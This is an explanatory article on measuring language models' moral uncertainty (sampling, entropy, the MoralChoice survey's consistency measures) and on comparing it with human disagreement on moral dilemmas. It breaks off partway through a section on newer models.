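# Whether language models' moral uncertainty tracks human moral disagreement

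## What a model's moral uncertainty is and how it is compared with human disagreement

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers adjust billions of numbers in the program until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow requests. People ask it moral questions, such as whether to report a friend who cheats, whether to help a dying parent end her life, or which of two patients should get the only kidney. A model gives the same verdict every time on some of these questions, but on others its verdict changes between attempts, or it sets out considerations on both sides without giving a verdict.

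People also agree more on some moral questions than on others. Nearly everyone thinks a driver should stop for a pedestrian, but almost any large group is divided over assisted suicide. Researchers have therefore asked whether models are uncertain about the questions that divide people, or about other questions for other reasons. Answering that requires measuring both the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement. There are several ways to measure each, and they can give very different results. Most published tests cover models released before the end of 2025, and a result for one model may not hold for its successors.

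### How a model produces an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A simple sampling routine then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same question can therefore produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" has 0.2, a hundred runs will give roughly eighty "yes" answers and twenty "no" answers.

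Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities from which a model samples each token. The model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of that score divided by the temperature. With two candidate answers, the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one are e^(gap/T), where gap is the difference between their scores and T is the temperature. Odds of 4 to 1 at temperature 1 become 2 to 1 (about 67/33) at temperature 2 and 16 to 1 (about 94/6) at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the model always takes the top-scoring token and almost all variation disappears, so consistent answers at that setting don't show how close the alternatives were. Temperature 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) used it in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* for MoralChoice,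 their survey of 28 models.

Raising the temperature cannot supply uncertainty that is missing from a model's probabilities. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to return one option 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. It returned the first option in all 200 separate runs. Across the targets they set, the gap between the top two scores ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. A gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to 1, and restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Some developers have removed the setting altogether. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a user supplies, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models.

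The probabilities depend on training. A model trained only to predict text, known as a base model, is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Instruction tuning fixes this by training the model on examples of requests with good replies. Preference training further adjusts the model using judgments, made by people or by another model, of which answers are better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict those judgments and then train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes newer methods that skip the second model and adjust the language model directly on the preference data.

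Both kinds of training work on one reply at a time, so if "yes" is the better reply, a model gets no reward for answering "no" on a fifth of its runs. Jang and colleagues suggest this as a reason why trained models settle on single answers, though they did not test it. They measured how far a model's answers lay from a requested split, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (a complete miss). For OLMo-2, an open model family whose developers released the model from every stage of training, the distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after a last stage of reinforcement learning. None of the requested splits concerned a moral question. Each stage also builds on the one before, so the figures show where the distance grows but do not isolate the effect of any one stage.

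Scherrer and colleagues found that several large commercial models gave firm answers even to morally ambiguous scenarios. They hypothesised that safety procedures such as preference training had given the models a preference that carried over to those scenarios.

Using base models does not easily solve the problem of instruction-tuned models varying too little. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports survey experiments on social attitudes, with 200 sampled responses to each short description. Instruction-tuned models varied less than the human respondents. Base models varied more erratically and gave far more invalid responses, so much of their spread may be noise.

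### Four signals that share one name

Writers on this subject use "uncertainty" for at least four things: sampled uncertainty, stated confidence, hedging and refusal. These can differ even for one model answering one question. Suppose a dying man asks his daughter whether his estranged son has forgiven him, and the son has not. A researcher asks a model whether the daughter should say that he has, and records all four signals.

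| Signal | What the researcher does | What comes back | What it suggests alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled uncertainty | Asks for one word, ten times over | "Yes", ten times | No doubt at all |
| Stated confidence | Asks how likely the answer is to be right | "Better than even" | A good deal of doubt |
| Hedging | Asks the question with no set format | Three paragraphs on honesty and comfort, no verdict | A good deal of doubt |
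| Refusal | Counts the replies that decline to answer | None | No doubt at all |

This model would look decisive in a study that recorded only the first row and cautious in a study of its free-form prose, and both findings would be correct for what each study measured.

Real models show gaps like this on questions that have nothing to do with morality. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-V3.1 was asked to choose the better way to bring on a sneeze. Its repeated answers agreed and were correct but included phrases such as "I think", and a score computed from the wording was low. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch. In its tests, models' stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities on the same questions. The worst failures came when accuracy was low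 and the probabilities were spread out, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

A model's stated confidence is also harder to interpret in moral cases. One typical prompt, which *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reproduces in full, shows the model its own earlier answer to a four-option question and asks how likely that answer is to be correct. The model picks one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). For a trivia question, the probability has a clear meaning. For the daughter's dilemma, 0.6 might mean a 60% chance that lying is right, that about 60% of people would agree, or nothing very definite. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also summarises research suggesting that such scores imitate the way people write about certainty in the training text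 and do not reflect the model's actual uncertainty.

Hedging and refusal are different behaviours, though both appear in the wording of a reply. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) separates them using short stories in which the evidence either settles a yes/no question or leaves it open. When the question is open, a model can write that something "might" be so, answer "I don't know", or give a low number on a scale from 1 to 5. A test that asks for only one of these responses can miss the other two.

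Refusals are the hardest responses to score because a researcher has to decide how to count a missing answer. In MoralChoice, some commercial models declined a small set of scenarios when asked directly. Scherrer and colleagues got answers by instructing the models not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions, and they excluded the remaining invalid replies. If a model gave no valid answer to one wording of a scenario, they assigned a probability of 0.5 for that wording, the same as for a model that split evenly between the two actions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) instead counts refusal as a third possible answer, so a model that always refuses scores as perfectly consistent rather than evenly split.

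### Entropy, the usual number

To put a figure on sampled uncertainty, researchers mostly use entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread. For two options, where p is the share of answers going to one of them, the formula is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and the result is in bits. (A share of zero contributes zero.)

If ten samples all agree, p is 1, both terms are zero, and the entropy is 0 bits. If they split 8/2, the larger share contributes 0.8 × 0.322 = 0.258 bits and the smaller contributes 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.464 bits, for a total of 0.72 bits. If they split 5/5, each half contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits, and the total is 1 bit, the maximum for two options.

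Entropy changes most when a model's answers are nearly unanimous. Going from a 10/0 split to 9/1 adds 0.47 bits, while going from 6/4 to 5/5 adds only 0.03. A model that gives a different answer once in ten runs therefore looks much less certain than one that always gives the same answer, while a model with a slight preference looks almost the same as one with none.

Small samples make this worse. A model that gives its favoured answer with probability 0.9 will still choose it in all ten samples about 35% of the time, so an entropy of zero does not prove that the model never gives the other answer. Scherrer and colleagues drew ten samples for each wording of an ambiguous scenario and five for each wording of a clear one, with six wordings of each scenario. With five samples, one differing answer gives an entropy of 0.72 bits, the same as an 8/2 split in ten.

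Entropy values also depend on the units used. Scherrer and colleagues treat an entropy of 0.7 as roughly an 80/20 split, which is right in bits. Some papers use natural logarithms, in which 0.69 is an even split between two options. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* does this, so its maximum for three possible answers is 1.10, rather than 1.58 as it would be in bits. Other studies divide by the maximum, so the highest possible value is 1 for any number of verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a normalized entropy of this kind, and reports that DeepSeek, which it describes as showing higher uncertainty, averaged only 0.157 over repeated verdicts on the same scenarios.

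Researchers can sometimes read a model's probability for each answer directly, which avoids the error that comes from small samples. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, gave 32 open models dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes had to hit one of two groups. They started the model's reply with the word "Case" and compared the scores it gave to "1" and "2" as the next token. This requires access to the scores, which many commercial interfaces, including GPT-4's, did not provide in 2023. It also measures only the first step of a forced reply, which may not match what the model would write after several paragraphs of deliberation.

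### Disagreement across people, indecision within one

The entropy formula also works on people's answers. If 80 people in 100 say the daughter should lie, the consensus level (the share who give the majority answer) is 0.8 and the entropy is 0.72 bits, the same as for a model whose answers split 8/2. The entropies are equal even though one describes disagreement among people and the other describes variation in a single model's answers. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) sorts its moral dilemmas by consensus level before comparing models with people.

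A survey that asks each person once and allows only yes or no can't distinguish disagreement from indecision. If half the residents of a town are sure the daughter should lie and the other half are sure she should not, the survey will return 50/50, an entropy of 1 bit. It will return the same result in a town where every resident feels torn and would answer differently from one day to the next, even though those residents have no standing disagreement.

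*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), a work on replacing human participants with models in studies of AI explanations, sets out the standard identity for separating the two:

total variance = average variance within each person + variance between people's averages.

Suppose that in one town half the residents always answer yes to a moral question and half always answer no, while in another town every resident is equally likely to give either answer. If yes is scored as 1 and no as 0, the variance of the answers is 0.25 in both towns. In the first town all of that variance is between people, and in the second all of it is within them. A fixed model under a fixed prompt is a single respondent, so its answers have no between-person variance. If it answers yes in five of ten samples, it resembles one resident of the second town, but the split doesn't show which kind of town the model is being compared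 with.

Measuring indecision requires a separate question. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) studied choices between two patients who both need the one available kidney, and in one experiment added the option of flipping a coin. People chose the coin flip far more often than the models did. Because hesitation has several sources, the study also replaced the coin flip with other options: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, the two are too similar, or more information is needed. Someone who needs more information has a different problem from someone who thinks both patients have an equal claim, but a single indecision rate would count them together.

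Results so far are discouraging for researchers who want to sample one model many times and treat the runs as a crowd. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people and one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to judge a person's ability from sentences containing "even" or "only", on a scale from 1 to 5. People's ratings of the "only" sentences averaged 4.31. The model rated every one of them 5 on every run, and on a subset of items its ratings barely changed as the temperature rose from 0 to 2. Brousse and Radpour conclude that variation between runs is noise around one fixed judgment, whereas variation between people reflects real differences in how they interpret a sentence. Newer models differ in how much their answers vary between runs. On the cognitive tasks in *CogGym* (2026), repeated samples at temperature 1 showed 72%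 of the human variability for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus.

Prompting a model to answer as different people does not make its answers match the spread of human opinion. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer public-opinion questions as respondents with different ages, incomes and party loyalties. In 57% of the pairings of a respondent with a question, all 50 runs gave the same answer, and the pooled answers were at a distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. Asking the same model, in one call, to describe how the public would split cut the distance to 0.22. A model can therefore have fairly good information about a disagreement and show hardly any of it in its own answers, so whether it has information that a question is contested should be measured separately from whether its verdict varies.

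Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing one model with many people on the grounds that a single deployed system will be asked similar questions many times. Without treating the model as a population, they ask whether its answers across repeated queries match the spread of human judgment on the same cases. This is a reasonable way to describe what users will encounter, since a thousand families who put the daughter's question to the same model may all get the same "yes". But the spread of those answers still doesn't measure how uncertain the model is, and a mismatch with the human spread doesn't show whether the model lacks the public's variety of views or a single person's hesitation.

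### Three readings, and where they part

The most favourable of three competing readings of the evidence is that models' uncertainty follows real difficulty, so that they answer firmly when one action is plainly better and waver when neither is. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* summarises the MoralChoice results this way, saying that most models can "appropriately express uncertainty" in ambiguous scenarios. It also expresses doubt about how much such benchmarks prove.

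A less comfortable reading is that models are too decisive on the moral questions that divide people, because training has removed the alternatives from their answers.

The last reading is that hedging is a by-product of training, and that models hedge on subjects similar to those where raters rewarded careful language, whether or not people disagree about them. Kwon and colleagues found that confidence varied more between their 32 models than between moral dimensions, which fits this reading.

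These readings are partly compatible because they often concern different signals. The model in the invented case hedges at length but never changes its verdict, so it could be evidence of both trained caution and over-decisiveness. The readings still differ on four points.

The comparison depends partly on how researchers established that people disagree. A scenario can be labeled "ambiguous" because somebody wrote it to be hard, without anyone having measured how the public answers it. A model that is uncertain about such a scenario matches the designers' expectations, but its uncertainty may not match public disagreement.

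A model's uncertainty may also depend on how the question is worded. If swapping the order of the two options reverses the model's verdict, then some of the measured spread in its answers comes from the layout of the question.

The readings also differ on whether a model and people are unsure about the same questions. A model could be as uncertain as the public on average but about the wrong questions, for example if it were confident about assisted suicide and unsure about returning a lost wallet.

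Surveys cannot settle the dispute over whether a model's moral uncertainty should match human disagreement. A population can split evenly on a question because half of it is misinformed, and an adviser who knew that would have no reason to be uncertain.

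## The case that models are unsure where moral questions are hard

People argue in writing about the moral questions that divide them, so a language model's training text includes decades of dispute over assisted dying, in newspaper columns, sermons and forum threads, but almost nothing in defence of drivers who speed up at a pedestrian crossing. A model that has learned to continue this text should be ready to answer a question about assisted dying either way, but a question about the crossing only one way. On the most favourable reading of the evidence, models are uncertain about the moral questions that divide people because they learned from text in which people disagreed.

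### Why training on text should have this effect

The way developers train base models gives the argument some force. For each token in the training text, the model receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. Suppose that "yes" follows a certain question in a share q of the texts and "no" follows it in the rest, and that the model gives "yes" a probability of p. Its average penalty is

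L(p) = −q log₂ p − (1 − q) log₂(1 − p).

This function is lowest where p equals q. If "yes" came next 60% of the time in a model's training data, the model does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.6, for an average penalty of 0.97 bits. Giving it a probability of 0.99 would raise the average penalty to 2.67 bits, because the penalty is large in the 40% of cases where "no" comes next. Training therefore heavily penalizes a base model for overconfidence about contested questions and for false balance about uncontested ones.

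The step from there to moral disagreement is less secure, because the share of text expressing a view may not match the share of people who hold it. People write more about what they dispute than about what they take for granted, and a few prolific writers can outweigh thousands who quietly hold the opposite view. No model is trained on the same dilemma thousands of times either, so it has to infer the proportions from passages on related subjects. Instruction tuning and preference training then change the probabilities.

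A cautious version of the argument allows for all this by claiming only that a model will be less certain about hard moral questions than about easy ones, not that its 60/40 split corresponds to a 60/40 split in the population. The main evidence for this weaker claim is MoralChoice, from which Scherrer and colleagues concluded that models' responses generally reflect how ambiguous the questions are. MINT Research repeated this conclusion in its review of work on moral competence.

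### How the survey worked

The scenarios are based on ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert's *Common Morality* (2004). Five forbid harm: do not kill, cause pain, disable, or deprive of freedom or pleasure. The other five protect trust: do not deceive, cheat, break promises or break the law, and do your duty. Each scenario has a short description addressed to "you" and two possible actions, at least one of which breaks a rule.

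In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios one action is plainly better. A driver approaching a pedestrian can slow down, for instance, or accelerate into them. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios there is something to be said against both actions. One of these concerns a mother who is terminally ill, in constant pain and wants to end her life. She asks for help, and the two actions are to refuse and to assist. Two OpenAI models wrote most of the scenarios, and the researchers relied on their own judgment, without polling the public, to decide which ones were hard. (The two halves add up to 1,367 scenarios. The paper also gives a total of 1,767, which some later work repeats.)

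Because a model's answer can depend on the layout of a question, Scherrer and colleagues put every scenario to each model in six ways. They used three templates:

- *A/B* labels the two actions and asks for a letter.
- *Repeat* asks the model to copy out the action it would take.
- *Compare* asks whether the model prefers one action over the other and wants a yes or a no.

The researchers used each template with the actions in both orders and cleared the model's context between questions so that no answer could influence the next. They collected 60 answers per model to each ambiguous scenario and 30 to each clear one, about 61,000 in all.

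Twelve of the 28 models were open, and the other 16 were available only through their owners' interfaces. The models ranged from Google's Flan-T5-small, with 80 million parameters, to GPT-4, whose size OpenAI had not published. All had some training in following instructions or holding a dialogue. The survey ran in May and June 2023, so none of the models is current.

A model can express one choice in many ways, such as "A", "A." or the full text of the action. The *action likelihood* therefore adds up the probabilities of every reply that expresses the same choice:

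p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over all replies s that express a preference for action a,

where x is the question. Nobody can list every possible reply, so Scherrer and colleagues estimated the action likelihood by sampling. A simple program matched each reply to an action, looking for an exact match, then for common variants, then for matching word stems. If eight of ten replies to one wording of the mother's scenario choose refusal, the estimated action likelihood of refusing is 0.8 for that wording.

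The *marginal action likelihood* is the average of these figures over the different wordings:

p(a | Z(x)) = Σ p(a | z(x)) p(z), summed over the wordings z in the set Z,

where p(z) is the weight of each wording. Scherrer and colleagues gave all six the same weight. They point out that this is the analyst's decision, since it is hard to establish how often real users phrase a question in each way, and that other weights could lead to other conclusions. The entropy of the averaged answers is the *marginal action entropy*, which is the survey's overall measure of a model's uncertainty about a scenario.

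### Telling doubt from sensitivity to wording

Two very different models can have the same marginal entropy. One model might be uncertain about the mother's request and refuse half the time under each of the six wordings. Another might ignore the content and always choose the first option. Depending on the wording, it would answer "A", copy out the first action, or say "yes" when asked whether it prefers the first action to the second. Three wordings put refusal first and three put assistance first, so this model would always refuse under three and always assist under the other three. Both models would refuse in half of their answers overall and have a marginal entropy of 1 bit.

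Scherrer and colleagues separate such cases with two further measures. One is the *average question-form-specific entropy* (QF-E), which is the entropy of a model's answers to each wording, averaged over the wordings. The model that picks each option half the time under every wording has a QF-E of 1 bit. The model that always picks the first option has a QF-E of 0, because its answer never varies under any one wording.

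*Question-form consistency*, or QF-C, measures how far the answers to each wording lie from the average over all wordings. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities. If p is the share of refusals under one wording and m is the average share over all six, the distance for that wording is

KL = p log₂(p/m) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − m)),

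and QF-C is 1 minus the average of the six distances. For the torn model, p and m are both 0.5, every logarithm is zero, and QF-C is 1. For the model that picks the first option, m is 0.5 but p is either 1 or 0. One term then vanishes and the other is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. All six distances are 1, so QF-C is 0.

The measures fit together exactly. If the wordings have equal weight, writing each logarithm as a difference and averaging gives

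marginal entropy = QF-E + (1 − QF-C).

Every bit of marginal entropy therefore comes either from doubt within a wording or from disagreement between wordings. Four invented models show the range, with the mother's scenario as the question:

| Invented model | Refuses when refusal comes first | Refuses when assistance comes first | Marginal entropy | QF-E | QF-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn under every wording | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
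| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leans towards the first option | 80% | 20% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Leans towards refusing | 80% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 |

The favourable reading depends on models behaving like the one in the top row. The model that leans towards the first option is harder to fit with that reading. Scherrer and colleagues class a model as uncertain if its QF-E is above 0.7 and as consistent if its QF-C is above 0.6. This model counts as both, although the order of the options decides which action it favours.

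The weights matter here too. If the survey had always listed refusal first, the model that picks the first option would have refused every time and looked completely certain.

Both measures also depend on sampling at temperature 1. For the NeurIPS version of the paper, Scherrer and colleagues reran six of the more uncertain models with other methods of choosing tokens, and the overall pattern of choices held. At temperature 0, however, QF-E is zero by construction, and all of the marginal entropy appears as inconsistency. A study that samples at temperature 0 therefore cannot distinguish a model that is uncertain about the moral question from one that reacts to the question's layout.

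### What the models did

On the clear scenarios, most models gave a high probability to the commonsense action. The failures often involved sports and games. Dealing oneself better cards from the bottom of the deck, taking a shortcut in a marathon, and faking a foul in basketball each had a marginal likelihood of 0.75 or more in at least seven of the 28 models. Fans argue about faked fouls, so a supporter of the favourable reading could explain that result, but the marathon result is harder to explain.

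Six models, the smallest in the survey, were noticeably unsure even on clear scenarios such as whether to run over a pedestrian, so this uncertainty does not track moral difficulty. QF-E and QF-C show that they were unsure for different reasons. Three small OpenAI models were certain under each wording but changed their answers when the order or the template changed. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that these models did not fully understand the instructions or were sensitive to changes in the prompt. Google's Flan-T5-small and two small models from the BigScience project gave similar answers across wordings but were unsure under all of them.

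Most models had a marginal likelihood near one half on the ambiguous scenarios. The researchers had expected this because the scenarios are hard to decide.

The best support for the favourable reading comes from comparing the survey's clear and ambiguous scenarios. Scherrer and colleagues found that a model's inconsistency between wordings was about the same on both. Marginal entropy is the sum of this inconsistency and the model's uncertainty within each wording, so the extra entropy on the ambiguous scenarios must come mostly from uncertainty within wordings. If models were unsure only because of how the questions were laid out, we would have no reason to expect their uncertainty to grow when the moral question got harder.

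Part of the increase could still come from the difference in sample size between the halves, because small samples make a model look more certain than it is. A model that answered every question by tossing a coin would have an average measured QF-E of about 0.83 bits with five samples per wording and 0.92 bits with ten. It would therefore seem slightly less certain about the ambiguous scenarios, which had ten, even though it answered both halves at random. This gap of 0.09 bits is too small to make near-unanimous answers look nearly even, but it is large enough to matter when comparing models that differ only slightly.

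The two sets of scenarios also differ in ways unrelated to ethics. The descriptions average 36 words in the ambiguous set and 15 in the clear set, while the actions average 8 words in the ambiguous set and 12 in the clear set. GPT-4 generated the clear scenarios from a description of the rule, and the older text-davinci-003 generated most of the ambiguous ones from handwritten examples. The survey cannot rule out that length or style partly explains why models were less sure about the ambiguous scenarios.

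The finding that "most models are uncertain" about hard cases is also based on marginal entropy, which includes the effects of wording. When each wording was scored separately, most models scored below the 0.7 threshold for uncertainty. If a model's marginal entropy is close to 1 bit and its entropy within individual wordings (QF-E) is below 0.7, at least about 0.3 bits of its uncertainty come from differences between wordings. Models may still be more uncertain on hard questions, but many that look evenly split in the overall figures leaned one way under any given wording.

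### The models that did not waver

Seven models kept a clear preference on most of the ambiguous scenarios: OpenAI's text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Instant v1.1 and Claude v1.3, and Google's PaLM 2 and Flan-T5-XL. Their marginal entropy averaged 0.7, about the same as for the invented model that leans towards refusing.

Four of them, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the two Claude models, agreed closely with each other. All four refused to assist the dying mother, each with a marginal likelihood of at least 0.75. They also agreed that the leader of a revolution should continue even though some people will be imprisoned or killed, and that a small island nation should restrict movement to contain a deadly virus. Across the ambiguous scenarios, the correlation between any two of the four was at least 0.75, while their correlation with any model in a second cluster, made up of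 open models and two from AI21, was never above 0.28. But in a scenario about a sister who refuses medicine for a dangerous condition, GPT-4 strongly preferred to force her to take it, and the other three strongly preferred to respect her wishes.

The assisted-suicide result counts against the favourable reading, that models are uncertain wherever the text they learned from is divided. On that reading, four models from three companies should have been divided about one of the most disputed questions in medical ethics. Scherrer and colleagues tentatively suggested that preference training had made the commercial models firm, while the open models, tuned only on academic tasks, kept their uncertainty.

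Someone who thinks models are unsure where moral questions are hard can accept that explanation. Models would then learn a spread of answers from text, and later training would narrow it in some of them. The argument about learning from people who disagree could still hold, but it may not apply to the models most people use, which have had the later training.

The survey's results give the explanation mixed support. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are about the same size by the estimates the survey used. OpenAI tuned the first on human demonstrations and replies that people rated highly, and trained the second with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Only the second is among the seven firm models, as the explanation predicts. But Flan-T5-XL was also firm, though Google tuned it only on academic tasks. Claude Instant v1.0 had the same kind of preference training as v1.1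 but is not among the seven. All seven are also large for their model families, so size could account for some of the pattern.

### Later evidence in its favour

In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave the MoralChoice scenarios to nine models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral, as part of a larger set of psychological tests. These models were also more uncertain about the ambiguous scenarios than about the clear ones, even though Li and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, which tends to hide uncertainty.

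In the same work, Li and colleagues also found that the models' answers became less consistent when the type of question changed. Across the whole set of tests, models were especially sensitive to changes in the prompt when the questions were challenging. This seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that inconsistency is about the same on easy and hard scenarios. If hard questions also make models more sensitive to wording, part of their extra uncertainty on those questions comes from the wording.

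*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* offers a different kind of support, from real disputes. Its 2,939 scenarios come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their lives and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The researchers asked four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V3) to judge the original stories and nearly 30,000 altered versions. A model's entropy on the original story predicted how easily its verdict would flip. The predicted chance of a flip was 15% to 25% when normalized entropy was about 0.05, and 35% to 55% when it was 0.4. The researchers describe the high-entropy stories as "open to multiple plausible judgments".

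One would expect this if variation in a model's answers indicated a borderline case, where a small change in the facts or how they are told can change the verdict. But this is only partial support, because any model whose answers are close to evenly split will flip more easily than one whose answers are lopsided, whatever the reason for the split.

In the same data, DeepSeek's verdict varied across repeated runs on only 13.4% of the stories, while any two of the four models disagreed on at least 22.7%. Stories on which models reach opposite verdicts are presumably among the harder ones, but on many of them a model gave the same verdict every time.

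Human moral disagreement may be easier to find across models than within one. MINT Research describes a 2025 evaluation in which Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven models more than 10,000 dilemmas from the same forum. The models differed sharply. Llama 2 blamed the person telling the story in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the person in 86.9%. Together, though, the models' verdicts came close to the human consensus. A group of models may therefore contain some of the variety in human opinion, but that does not help someone who gets one firm verdict from one model.

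MINT Research also reports evidence that models have learned some of the structure of human moral judgment as well as its vocabulary. Fränken and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 2, like people, judged it worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. If models learn distinctions like that from text, it is more plausible that they also learn which moral questions are hard.

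The review's main objection is to the material in such tests. Kilov and colleagues (2025) compared models with people who had no special training in ethics. The models generally did better on standard published vignettes. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that mixed the morally important facts with irrelevant details and had no loaded language to point them out. On these, several models did significantly worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to identify the important facts dropped sharply.

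Like the standard vignettes, each ambiguous scenario in MoralChoice describes a conflict in a few sentences and offers exactly two actions, so the model doesn't have to find the dilemma itself. A model's uncertainty about the mother's request is a response to a difficulty that the question makes plain. In a long message from a user about a parent's care, the difficulty may be hard to pick out from the other details, and a model that doesn't detect it has no basis for uncertainty.

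The age of the models studied also weakens the case that models are unsure where moral questions are hard. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 mostly newer models on scenarios from the ambiguous half of MoralChoice and found them more decisive than the 2023 models.

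## The case that models are too decisive where people disagree

Many thoughtful people disagree about whether to help a dying parent end her life, but a language model asked about this twice will probably give the same answer both times, with no sign of that disagreement. Critics who think models are too decisive see this as a fault. Dickerson and colleagues argue that a system that gives a single recommendation hides reasonable disagreement, and that people may then find the recommendation harder to contest.

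To show that models are too decisive, a researcher needs people's answers to the same questions. The 2023 MoralChoice survey included none, so it could show that GPT-4 was firm about assisted suicide but not that it was firmer than the public. Several later studies gave people and models the same dilemmas.

### Everyday disputes

For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, researchers collected posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where strangers judge other people's quarrels, and had a model retell them without the forum's jargon. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. Each judgment includes a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and a reason for it.

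The researchers told ten models to act as impartial moral evaluators and asked for a verdict, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", with a short reason. They put each dilemma to a model once for every human judgment they had. The gap for a dilemma is then

gap = |share of people answering "acceptable" − share of runs answering "acceptable"|.

If 18 of 32 people and 31 of 32 runs answer "acceptable", the shares are 0.56 and 0.97 and the gap is 0.41.

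At temperature 1, OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o mini had the smallest average gaps of the ten models, with 0.23, 0.24 and 0.25. Three Claude models ranged from 0.29 to 0.33, and the other four models from 0.31 to 0.34. Every model had a larger gap at temperature 0, up to 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The gap was small where at least nine in ten people agreed, and it grew as agreement fell. Where people split almost evenly, it reached about 0.34 for the OpenAI models, which often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". To test whether the forum's demographics explained the mismatch, the researchers prompted models to answer as Reddit users of particular ages and genders. The average gap was then 0.27 to 0.29, slightly larger than the OpenAI models' average without a persona.

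### How large a gap to expect

The gap grows with human disagreement partly because of arithmetic, so its growth is weaker evidence that models are too decisive than it seems. A model that always gives the majority verdict has a gap equal to 1 minus the consensus level, which is 0.05 where 95% of people agree and 0.45 where 55% agree. A model that tosses a coin on every dilemma has a gap equal to the consensus level minus 0.5, which is largest where people agree most.

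The dataset has almost the same number of dilemmas in each of five bands of consensus. Taking the midpoint of each band gives the gaps that these two invented models would have:

| Consensus level | Always gives the majority verdict | Tosses a coin every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
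| All dilemmas | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both models have an average gap of 0.25, although one is always decisive and the other never is. The best real models scored between 0.23 and 0.25, so their average gap alone does not show whether they are too decisive.

The pattern across the bands is more informative. A gap that grows with disagreement resembles the column for the majority verdict, which supports the claim that models are too decisive. But where people split almost evenly, a model that never varied its answer would have a gap of at least about 0.45. The OpenAI models had a gap of 0.34, so they must have varied their answers on some of these dilemmas. If people split exactly evenly, a gap of 0.34 would fit a model that answers 84/16 on every dilemma (an entropy of 0.63 bits). It would fit equally well a model that is unanimous on 68% of the dilemmas and matches people perfectly on the rest.

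Small samples also add a little to the gap. Even if a model's probability of answering "acceptable" exactly equalled the human share, 32 runs would produce an average gap of about 0.07 on evenly divided dilemmas and about 0.03 where 95% of people agree.

Over-decisiveness explains some of the mismatch with people, but these models also made mistakes about which verdict most people favour. If the OpenAI models' average gap was 0.34 in the lowest band and 0.24 overall, it was about 0.21 or 0.22 in the other four bands. A model that always gave the majority verdict would average 0.20 there, and a larger gap is possible only if a model sometimes wavered where people largely agreed, or sided with the minority. The same holds for the seven models with overall averages above 0.25.

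### Newer models on the MoralChoice dilemmas

The ten models in that study date from early 2025 or earlier. In November 2025, Sauter and Schirmer tested newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 302 scenarios from the ambiguous half of MoralChoice, with the original six wordings and ten samples for each. For each scenario, they estimated how likely each model was to choose the action that breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages.

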